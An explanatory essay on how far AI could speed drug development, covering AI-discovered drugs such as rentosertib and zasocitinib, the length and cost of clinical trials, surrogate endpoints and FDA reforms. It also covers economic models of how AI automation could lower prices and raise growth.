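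Insilico Medicine used one AI program to rank possible targets, combining molecular data from scarred tissue with evidence from scientific papers and patents. The program's top choice among one class of enzymes was TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis before, according to Zuojun Xu, the doctor leading the Phase III trial. A second program designed molecules to block it. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate for the last round of tests before human trials, compared with the typical 2.5 to 4 years elsewhere. That would save one to three years of a process that usually takes ten to fifteen.

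The Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II, enrolled 71 patients in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day) for 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

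The rise is striking because lung capacity normally only declines in this disease. Patients on higher doses also tended to do better, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual readings could have shifted the average substantially, and twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

The Phase III trial is meant to establish whether the drug works. The first patient took it in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), which plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year, and the trial will also record how long patients go before their disease gets worse. Lung capacity is a surrogate endpoint, meaning that it stands in for what patients care about, in this case breathing comfortably and staying alive. About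 six years ago nobody was trying to treat this disease by blocking TNIK, so a clear success would be strong evidence that AI can choose good targets.

The main results are due around October 2029. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III if everything goes well.

Insilico also reports that the drug lowered patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which estimate a person's age from measurements of the body. Nobody has shown that lowering this estimate makes people live longer.

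### Zasocitinib and the argument over the AI label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese company Takeda is developing it. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (entries checked in mid-November 2026). The FDA has agreed to review the drug faster than usual and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

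Those are very good results, but it is doubtful how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics simulations of how they would behave. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said he would not describe the drug as the "first AI-approved drug", since the company had found the compound in 2020, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The drug blocks TYK2, an immune-signalling protein that researchers already knew was a good target. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a pill against it since 2022.

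Zasocitinib's target was already proven, so its developers didn't have to answer the hardest question in drug development, which is whether acting on the target will treat the disease. Its approval would show that computers can help chemists make a very good molecule for a proven target. That is useful to people with psoriasis, but it would be little evidence that AI can find treatments for diseases like Alzheimer's, where nobody is sure which target is right.

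The same is true of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. Generate Biomedicines used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients would need an injection only every six months. Its target, an immune signal called TSLP, was already well known. Two Phase III trials of 786 people each should have results in late 2028 or early 2029.

Merck and Moderna also use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour a personalised treatment should teach the immune system to attack. They have announced that a Phase III trial of this treatment, given with an existing cancer drug, met its goals for keeping cancer from returning or spreading. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes this as AI helping with decisions about individual patients rather than developing drugs wholesale.

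### Drugs that failed

The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020, was DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The British company Exscientia designed it with a Japanese partner in less than 12 months, compared with a typical time of about four and a half years. The partners dropped it after Phase I even though it appeared safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review. Such a drug could count as a pass because of its safety results or as a failure because its developers dropped it. In October 2023 Exscientia also stopped a trial of a cancer drug, EXS21546, because it doubted it could find a dose that was both effective and safe enough.

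BenevolentAI, another British company, tested a cream called BEN-2293 on 91 adults with eczema. After 28 days it had proved safe, but it did not reduce their itching or inflammation enough. The company announced the result in April 2023 and cut 180 jobs. Given the pass rates, one would expect to see drugs like this, which are safe but do not help patients.

Recursion, an American company that bought Exscientia in 2024, tested REC-994 on people with cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. In Phase II, the clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. But there was little sign that patients felt or functioned better, and longer follow-up did not confirm the early trend on brain scans. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, along with two others. The evidence for rentosertib is also an encouraging measurement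 from a small trial, so it may not hold up either.

Verge Genomics used AI to find a new target for treating ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the resulting drug missed its goal in an early trial. In patients taking it, a blood protein that indicates nerve damage rose instead of falling. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics simulations, abandoned a cancer drug in August 2025 after it killed two patients in a Phase I trial.

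These failures are not unusual, since most drugs fail, but they count against the idea that a company with good enough software can avoid the usual failure rate.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs has more money to pursue that idea than almost anyone. Google's parent company, Alphabet, set it up in 2021 to build a drug business on AlphaFold. It has signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion, and it raised $600 million in 2025 and another $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said at the time that "our drug design engine works".

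Isomorphic is behind schedule in testing its drugs in patients. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, said that its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. IntuitionLabs found that by the end of July, Isomorphic had still not named a drug it intended to test.

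## Would clinical trials hold the gains back?

A drug that works still has to spend years in testing before doctors can prescribe it. *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the median time in human trials at 8.3 years. Average trial time rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. Since 1992, the FDA has cut its review of finished applications from 26.6 months to 9.9, so that review is now a small part of the wait.

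### What faster discovery does to the timeline

If discovery, meaning all the work before human trials, takes five years and trials take eight, a new drug takes 13 years. If AI made discovery ten times faster, that stage would take six months and the total would fall to 8.5 years.

The table shows some other cases. The 20% cut in trial time comes from an estimate, cited by OpenAI, of how much time AI could save by helping companies design trials, find eligible patients and spot failing trials early.

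| Case | Discovery | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 8 years | 13 years | none |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 1.5 times |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 times |
| Ten times faster, trials 20% shorter | 0.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 1.9 times |
| Ten times faster, trials half as long | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.9 times |
| Ten times faster, one-year trials | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8.7 times |

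Only the last row comes close to the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects.

These totals are the wait for a single drug. Companies can run many trials at once, so ten times as many good candidates could become ten times as many approved drugs, if there were enough patients, hospitals and money for the trials. But the first would still take 8.5 years, near the end of the five to ten years in which Amodei expects a century of progress. If researchers needed one drug's full results before they could design a better one, the second would arrive 17 years after the start. Early trials often reveal a failure within two or three years, so the delay would usually be shorter, but a few such rounds would still take most of a decade.

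### Why strong drugs need smaller trials

Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. He expects powerful AI to produce drugs with much larger effects, which would take about a year from start to finish.

The statistics support him on the size of trials. Some patients get better or worse whatever they take, and a small benefit is hard to pick out from that variation. In a trial that counts bad events, such as deaths or fractures, a standard formula gives the number of events that researchers need to see:

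events ≈ 31.4 / (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the risk on the drug divided by the risk without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 untreated patients has the event each year and the trial lasts three years.

| The drug cuts the risk by | Events needed | People needed |
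|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 250 | about 9,700 |
| 50% | about 65 | about 2,900 |
| 80% | about 12 | about 670 |

A trial of a drug that prevents 80% of events needs about a fourteenth as many people as a trial of one that prevents 30%. If the drug worked immediately, the company could also enrol 2,000 people and finish the trial in a year.

Such a small trial would provide much less evidence about safety, though. Of the 670 people in the last row, 335 would take the drug. If none of them had a particular side effect, the drug could still cause it in as many as 1 in 110 patients. A company that hoped to treat millions of people would want to detect a side effect that common.

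Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. The vaccines worked extremely well. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, 162 of the 170 people who fell ill with COVID-19 had received the placebo. But the trial produced a result within months because it had about 43,000 volunteers and the virus was spreading widely. Testing an equally effective drug for preventing Alzheimer's would take longer, because researchers would have to wait for healthy volunteers to develop dementia.

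### Teslo's reply

Amodei discussed clinical trials again in February 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei answered that trials would become much faster, "but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose trials took a year.

Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei conflates the chance that a drug will succeed, which AI may well improve, with the time it takes to run the trial. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfying unclear regulations and shipping vials that have to stay cold take just as long for a good drug as for a bad one. She compares this to housing in London, where people have known how to build homes for centuries but planning rules stop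 them. Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei. The transcript shows that Patel brought it up, but Amodei's 2024 essay had given about the same number, so her criticism still applies to him.

Teslo is right that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial. A blood-pressure pill may be almost certain to work and still prevent so few strokes that a company needs thousands of patients to prove it. But Amodei's 2024 argument is mainly about the size of a drug's effect, and a larger effect does allow a smaller trial. A reader's reply on the site of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, argues that if every patient in a trial were perfectly healthy a few months later, nobody would need 15 years of studies to know that the drug worked. Teslo accepts that companies can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she does not think this is a general solution.

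She also argues that AI could make trials a formality only after researchers had run many more of them. Phase III trials mostly confirm that a drug works, while Phase I and II trials mainly teach researchers how it behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Most AI systems for drug discovery have learned from cells in dishes and from animals. To predict reliably which drugs will work, they would need a great deal of data from people, and most of that has to come from early trials. Each round of improvement in these systems would take as long as the trial that supplied the data.

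The second argument seems stronger, because it applies even if AI eventually produces drugs as good as Amodei hopes. The better laboratory models he expects AI to build would help, but researchers would still have to check them against results in patients.

The two now agree on much of the remedy. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some tests, such as toxicity tests in a second animal species. He also suggests synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare treated patients with records of earlier ones so they can recruit fewer people to take a placebo.

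### Why so few companies develop osteoporosis drugs

Osteoporosis, which makes bones break easily, is Teslo's main example of good science failing to attract investment. More than 10 million Americans have it, and about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Researchers also have an unusually good animal model. If they remove a female rat's ovaries, she loses bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rat usually help women. As a result, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases.

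Teslo, however, counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development. Fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk, and they depend partly on luck and on how often someone falls. A Phase III trial usually needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

Merck's drug odanacatib shows how much a company can lose when a drug fails. The Institute for Progress, in *Proxy Praxis*, describes a 12-year programme that enrolled more than 16,000 women and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but a later analysis found that it raised the risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it.

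Trial costs are probably not the whole explanation. Older drugs already reduce fractures, so a new one has to beat them or offer something else. Fewer than 15% of people who have had a fracture get any drug for it, and few patients have taken romosozumab, approved in 2019, partly because of its price and a warning about heart risks. A company might hesitate to enter this market even if trials were cheap. Still, the case is a serious problem for the view that better prediction will be enough, because prediction here is already good.

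Budish, Roin and Williams found in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015) that private cancer research is skewed towards drugs that companies can test quickly, such as those for late-stage patients, and away from early treatment and prevention. One reason is that a patent lasts a fixed time, so every extra year of testing leaves one year fewer to sell the drug without competition. Another may be that companies are too impatient.

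According to Teslo's summary of the study, blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. About 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on quick substitute measurements rather than on survival, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers differ in other ways too, so trial length may not explain the whole funding gap. The economists estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise research spending on it by 7% to 23%. If AI made drugs better but trials stayed as slow as they are, Teslo expects the money would keep going to diseases with quick trials, while others lagged.

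### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint can make a trial much shorter. If a company can measure bone density after two years instead of waiting for thousands of people to break bones, it also needs far fewer patients.

Getting regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate took 12 years, even though doctors had used it since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial had already recorded it. In 2013, academics started a project called SABRE to pool the old results. Many companies held the data, some had since merged or sold the drugs, and lawyers had to agree terms for each set. SABRE combined records from more than 150,000 people in about 50 randomised trials. Its total budget was around $2 million, some of it from the National Dairy Council. Companies had little reason to pay more, because once the FDA accepts a surrogate, every competitor can use it free.

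The group submitted its first formal letter to the FDA in 2018. The agency promised a decision by January 2025 but did not give one until December 2025, when it accepted the change in hip bone density over 24 months as a surrogate for fractures in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis (FDA, 2025).

People disagree about how much time this will save in osteoporosis trials. The Institute for Progress expects trials of 500 to 1,000 people that last under 18 months and cost less than $100 million. That looks too quick, since the FDA's measure takes 24 months. Dennis Black, one of SABRE's leaders, estimated in Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) that trials would need 2,000 people over two to three years, instead of 10,000 over five.

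A surrogate can also mislead. In an earlier trial, fluoride made patients' bones denser but did not prevent fractures, because it changed the bone's chemistry and made it more brittle. That result made regulators wary of bone density for decades. SABRE addressed this concern by showing that across many trials, drugs that raised density more also prevented more fractures. The link was strong for spine fractures and less certain for hip fractures, which are rarer. It was still stronger than the link between diastolic blood pressure and stroke, which doctors have long trusted.

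Even a reliable surrogate measures only a drug's benefit. A two-year trial of 1,000 people would probably have missed the strokes that ended odanacatib's development, and doctors would have discovered them after prescribing the drug widely. Regulators could approve drugs earlier and require companies to keep following patients, but this would expose more people to any hidden harm.

### Starting sooner and changing course midway

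Other delays come before the first volunteer takes the drug. In Australia, an ethics committee at or near the hospital reviews most early trials, and the company then notifies the national regulator instead of asking its permission. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial. Dosing can begin within five to six weeks, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*.

In the United States, a company must submit an Investigational New Drug (IND) application before it can test a drug in people. The FDA has 30 days to object, but other steps take longer. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reports in *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) that companies take an average of 380 days to submit the application after asking for a first meeting with the FDA, partly because they do not know how much data the agency wants and so collect too much. Ethics review and contract negotiations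 can then add as much as 13 months.

Copying Australia might save about a year, which is modest for any one drug. But the saving would come in the early trials that teach researchers the most, so it would repeat each time they tested a new idea.

Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial while it is running, under rules they set in advance. They can drop a failing dose or assign more new patients to the treatment that looks best. A platform trial tests several drugs against one shared placebo group and adds new drugs as old ones finish. If five companies would each have recruited 300 people to take a placebo, sharing one group of 300 could reduce the number of placebo patients by 1,200.

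Researchers can also plan to stop a trial early if the drug is clearly working. They need a stricter threshold for this, because each check is another chance for a useless drug to look effective by luck. Researchers who checked the data five times, using the usual 5% standard each time, would declare a useless drug effective about 14% of the time. A drug with a very large effect would meet the stricter threshold quickly, so early stopping suits the drugs Amodei has in mind. It helps little with diseases in which nothing measurable happens for years.

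### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has acted in most of these areas. In July 2025 it let Entera Bio plan a Phase III trial using bone density, five months before it accepted the measure for all companies. In December 2025 it qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps assess liver disease in trials.

In 2026 the FDA revised its draft guidance to explain when one rigorous trial, plus supporting evidence, can be enough for approval. Running one trial instead of two will probably save more money than time, since companies often run two Phase III trials at once. The agency also issued new drafts on platform trials and on replacing some animal tests. It says that companies can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first trial needs.

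On 15 September the FDA (2026) launched a pilot in which outside experts, such as university hospitals, help companies prepare their IND applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The pilot is voluntary and does not change the FDA's safety standards. The first applications under it should come in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). On 30 September ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds risky health research, announced a programme called SURPASS. It would combine AI simulations with platform trials that never formally end, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026). ARPA-H was still collecting proposals in November.

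China's regulator has also halved its review time for eligible new drugs, to 30 working days. American officials are acting partly because they fear losing early trials to China, which overtook the United States in Phase I trials in 2021.

Most of the American changes affect the months before testing starts. Taking 6 to 12 months off a 13-year path shortens it by 4% to 8%. The bone density decision could save more, but it covers only one disease. The Institute for Progress counts only five such measures going through the same FDA programme.

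### Drugs against ageing

Ageing is the hardest case, because even a very effective drug would take years to show its effect on how long people live. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If a pill halved the speed of ageing from the first day, the risk would double every 16 years instead. After one year, people taking it would be only about 4% less likely to die than people on a placebo, and after eight years about 29% less likely. A one-year trial would almost certainly miss even an effect this large.

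This weakens Amodei's argument that strong drugs pass trials quickly. A pill that reversed existing damage might show results much sooner, but one that only slowed ageing would not. Researchers can watch a drug lengthen rats' lives because rats live only about three years. Amodei says some drugs extend rats' maximum lifespan by 25% to 50%. Confirming directly that a person who is 50 in 2030 could live to 150 would take until 2130.

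Amodei recognises the problem and guesses that the most important thing missing is a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing. This would let researchers test a drug in months, refine it and test it again. He also lists ageing among the areas where regulators most need surrogate endpoints.

Ageing clocks will be difficult to validate. SABRE could check bone density against fracture counts from about 50 trials, including trials of drugs that worked. Nobody has a set of trials in which drugs slowed human ageing, so researchers cannot do the same for ageing clocks, including the six on which rentosertib did well. To validate a clock, they would need at least one long trial of a drug that worked, and they would have to choose that drug without a validated clock.

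A company could avoid some of this delay by testing its drug against one disease of old age, such as heart disease, for which trials already have accepted endpoints. If the trial succeeded, patients would get the drug years sooner, though doctors would still not know whether it slowed ageing or only protected the heart.

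## How would AI make consumer goods cheaper?

Few consumer goods have to pass anything like a clinical trial, so how far AI could cut their prices depends mostly on what they cost to make. That cost is what a firm pays for all the tasks involved. To make and sell a chair, people or machines have to design it, cut the wood, drive it to a shop, keep the accounts and handle complaints.

### How a task gets cheaper

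Firms usually give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy on this rule and assumes that competition pushes each price down to cost. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour costs $3 per invoice. Firms won't use a program that costs $4 per invoice, but they will switch to it once it costs $2.99.

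Jones and Tonetti prove that if machines improve smoothly, firms replace a person with a machine just as the two become equally expensive, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the person. They estimate this gap in improvement at about 3.6 percentage points a year for American private business since 1950 and 9.5 for the computer industry. At 3.6 points, the cost of using a machine relative to a person halves in about 19 years, and at 9.5 points in about seven.

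AI may cut costs suddenly rather than gradually. If one year's model cannot check invoices at all and the next year's does it for a cent, firms save nearly the whole cost of checking them on the day they switch.

Automating new tasks has raised productivity much more than improving machines at tasks they already did. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if existing machines had improved at the same pace. These numbers are shaky because the economists had ChatGPT estimate the share of tasks machines did in each decade. When they assumed that automation had been half as fast, the 3.6-point gap fell to 0.1.

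### Why advice could get cheap while care and housing do not

Suppose an accountant charges $300 for a tax return. Of that, $240 pays for reading documents, working out the tax and writing it up, and $60 pays for meeting the client, rent and insurance. If AI did the $240 of work for $24, the return could sell for $84. The customer gets that price only if firms compete for the work and the law doesn't require an accountant to redo it all before signing.

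AI itself has been getting cheaper very quickly. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis studied sales through OpenRouter, a service that connects businesses to many AI models, and found that the price of "intelligence" had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open-source models also cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, according to their abstract, reprinted in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. This price gap makes it hard for any one supplier to keep its prices high.

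Suppose a night of home care for someone with dementia also costs $300, of which $15 pays for scheduling and paperwork. Cutting that $15 to a tenth would save $13.50. The other $285 pays for the carer's time, and the carer cannot look after twice as many people on the same night.

The price of that night could even rise. As other work becomes more productive, employers there can pay more, so care agencies have to raise wages to keep their staff even though each carer does no more than before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, pay in the jobs AI does not affect is 34% higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI, which would bring the carer's part of the bill to about $380. Office workers' pay in the same scenario ends up 11.5% lower than without AI, so they would find care much harder to afford.

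AI could make drawings and permit applications for housing cheaper, and better machines might cut the cost of building. But AI will not create more land, as Taylor (2026) points out. If planning rules limit how many homes a city can have, buyers will still compete for the same number of homes, and most of the savings on construction would probably go to landowners.

Most consumer goods, such as shirts and frying pans, require some design, marketing and bookkeeping, which AI could do, but they also require materials, energy, factory labour and transport. Cheaper office work would lower their prices somewhat. Prices would fall much further only if machines did more of the physical work and fuel and materials also became cheaper.

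### The weak-links model

The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. Weak links are tasks that output depends on and that stay slow or costly after machines take over the others. Jones and Tonetti's model centers on weak links and gives a formula for what happens when one or more tasks become free.

Let *s* be the task's share of all costs. Let σ (the Greek letter sigma) measure how easily firms can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. If σ is 0, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like one driver per bus. If σ is 1, firms can make do with less and less of any task by using enough of the others, and making even one task free would give unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti think σ is well below 1. If the task becomes free and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

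(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the factor is 1/(1 − *s*). Automating a task raises output by about 2% if the task makes up 2% of costs, doubles it if the task makes up half, and multiplies it by ten if the task makes up 90%. The table also gives results for σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and for the case where the workers who used to do the task move to the remaining tasks.

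| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 33% (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so on these assumptions unlimited free software would make the country only about 1% or 2% richer. Companies would still need people to decide what the software should do and trucks to deliver their goods.

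Cognitive work accounts for a much larger share of national income, about a third. Labour receives about two-thirds, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. Making all of that work free would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5. Most of the gain would come well before the work was free, since making it ten times as productive would already raise output by 43% at σ = 0.5. This is one reason why a thousandfold fall in the price of AI need not have a dramatic effect in the shops.

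The last column uses a different exponent, −1/(1 − σ), which Jones and Tonetti derive for a simplified economy where people are equally good at every task. If half the tasks become free and the workers who did them move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers, so output doubles a second time. If 90% become free, each remaining task has ten times as many workers. In practice, a translator can't immediately become an electrician, and Korinek and colleagues include the unemployment that occurs while people search for work in other occupations. The "stay put" columns are closer to the first few years after automation, and the last column is closer to what might happen decades later.

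The answer depends on σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers, which they say should give an upper limit on σ. One survey of those studies puts the average at 0.3, while others find 0.4 to 0.7. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some estimates for occupations are above 1.

The history of computers also suggests that computing can't easily replace other inputs. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s to about 3.0% now. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown as computing got cheaper.

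### What robots would add

If machines did the physical work as well as the cognitive work, they would eliminate about two-thirds of costs instead of one-third. At σ = 0.5, that would triple output with everything else fixed, instead of raising it by half. Robots could also build more robots and factories, so everything else would not stay fixed. Jones and Tonetti find that, in theory, growth speeds up without limit once machines can do every task. In the real economy, land, energy and raw materials would still be scarce.

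For shoppers, robots would matter most for things that would stay expensive with software alone, such as building, cooking, cleaning, delivery and care. Reliability may be a bigger obstacle than the robot's price. A $50,000 robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $2.50 an hour before power and repairs, or $5 for an hour's worth of human work if it were half as fast as a person. But it would save nothing if someone paid $30 an hour had to watch it all the time.

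Opinions differ widely on how soon that will happen. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade. The blogger argues that the software can already learn about as well as people can and mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. The blogger cites two research projects, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, as signs that better software can make up for clumsy robot hands.

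Experience so far is less encouraging. In a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones used self-driving cars to show how long the last weak links take to automate. More than 20 years have passed since driverless cars raced across the desert in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Driving is in some ways easier to automate than care, since every car does roughly the same job on roads with marked lanes. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will still do some tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient through the night.

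### How fast could the economy grow?

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Automation raises output, some of the extra output goes to research, and the research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. They run the model with this loop at two speeds.

In the slow version, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 19%. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. A higher path in Jones's May slides reaches 13%. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model no longer describes anything possible.

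In the slow version, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy in which machines eventually do everything with one in which they never manage the last 3% of tasks. The two growth paths look the same for the next 75 years. Eventually, growth explodes in the first economy and falls in the second to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

The slow forecast is sensitive to the value chosen for σ. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the research loop with a single number. Growth settles at a steady rate if that number is below 1 and runs away if it is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. Using σ = 0.5 instead of 0.3 in their rough formula raises the slow version to about 1.3. Runaway growth could still be many decades off, but it would no longer require AI to break with the past.

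The table sets these forecasts beside others.

| Forecast | Growth | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines take it over gradually, as in the past |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | 10% to 13% a year by 2040 | Machines do nearly all of it by about 2060 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI | No rapid advance in robots by 2030 |
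| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Output in 2030 is 8.3% higher | Same |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Output in 2030 is 32% higher, growing 15% a year | Same |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Robots match people by about 2030 |

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey argues that the model leaves out most of what is new about AI. He points out that a single stock of ideas improves every task in the model, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. This is fair, but inventors have always had this incentive, so the historical data should already include some of its effect. His other objections are harder to answer from history. The model has no separate role for AI that improves AI, and it does not count AI agents as extra workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.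 Coey offers no growth forecast of his own and admits that suggesting additions to a model is much easier than building one.

The Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure and expects that different inputs would give growth like the 30% in the table. The argument is that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck, so growth depends on how soon machines can do nearly everything, including physical work. Other economists have reached a similar result. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 paper on AI and research, describes a growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

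The main dispute is over when the last essential human tasks will be automated, and the biggest part of it concerns general-purpose robots. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, too early to show much effect from recent AI, which is a weakness. The Bayesian Investor relies on METR's measurements, which show rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that the trend will carry over to physical work. But METR's tasks are mostly software, so they are weak evidence of whether a machine can find a fault behind a plaster wall.

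In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% by 2030 without robots, because AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. They find that faster research adds very little this soon, since even in that scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. They call this a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

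### What prices and productivity show so far

So far, AI has pushed some prices up. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by US Federal Reserve staff, reports that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. AI could still make things cheaper in the end, but the demand for chips has come before most of the savings.

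The AI boom may have hurt housing indirectly. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) notes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the boom reached an economy that already had full employment and too much inflation. Central banks keep interest rates higher in those conditions, which discourages house building. Spending on data centres and the equipment in them is now about 2.5% of GDP, while construction of factories, offices and warehouses has fallen over the past year.

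In November 2026, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the AI boom on American GDP. He estimated that data centres alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because he assumes that 75% of the extra investment went on imports, which don't add to American production. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. These estimates cover only extra demand. Furman left out any increase in how much a worker can produce with AI because the signs of it are "debatable and not large".

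The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, quotes his earlier estimate that data centres and related investment supplied roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure looks very different, but imported equipment probably explains most of the gap.

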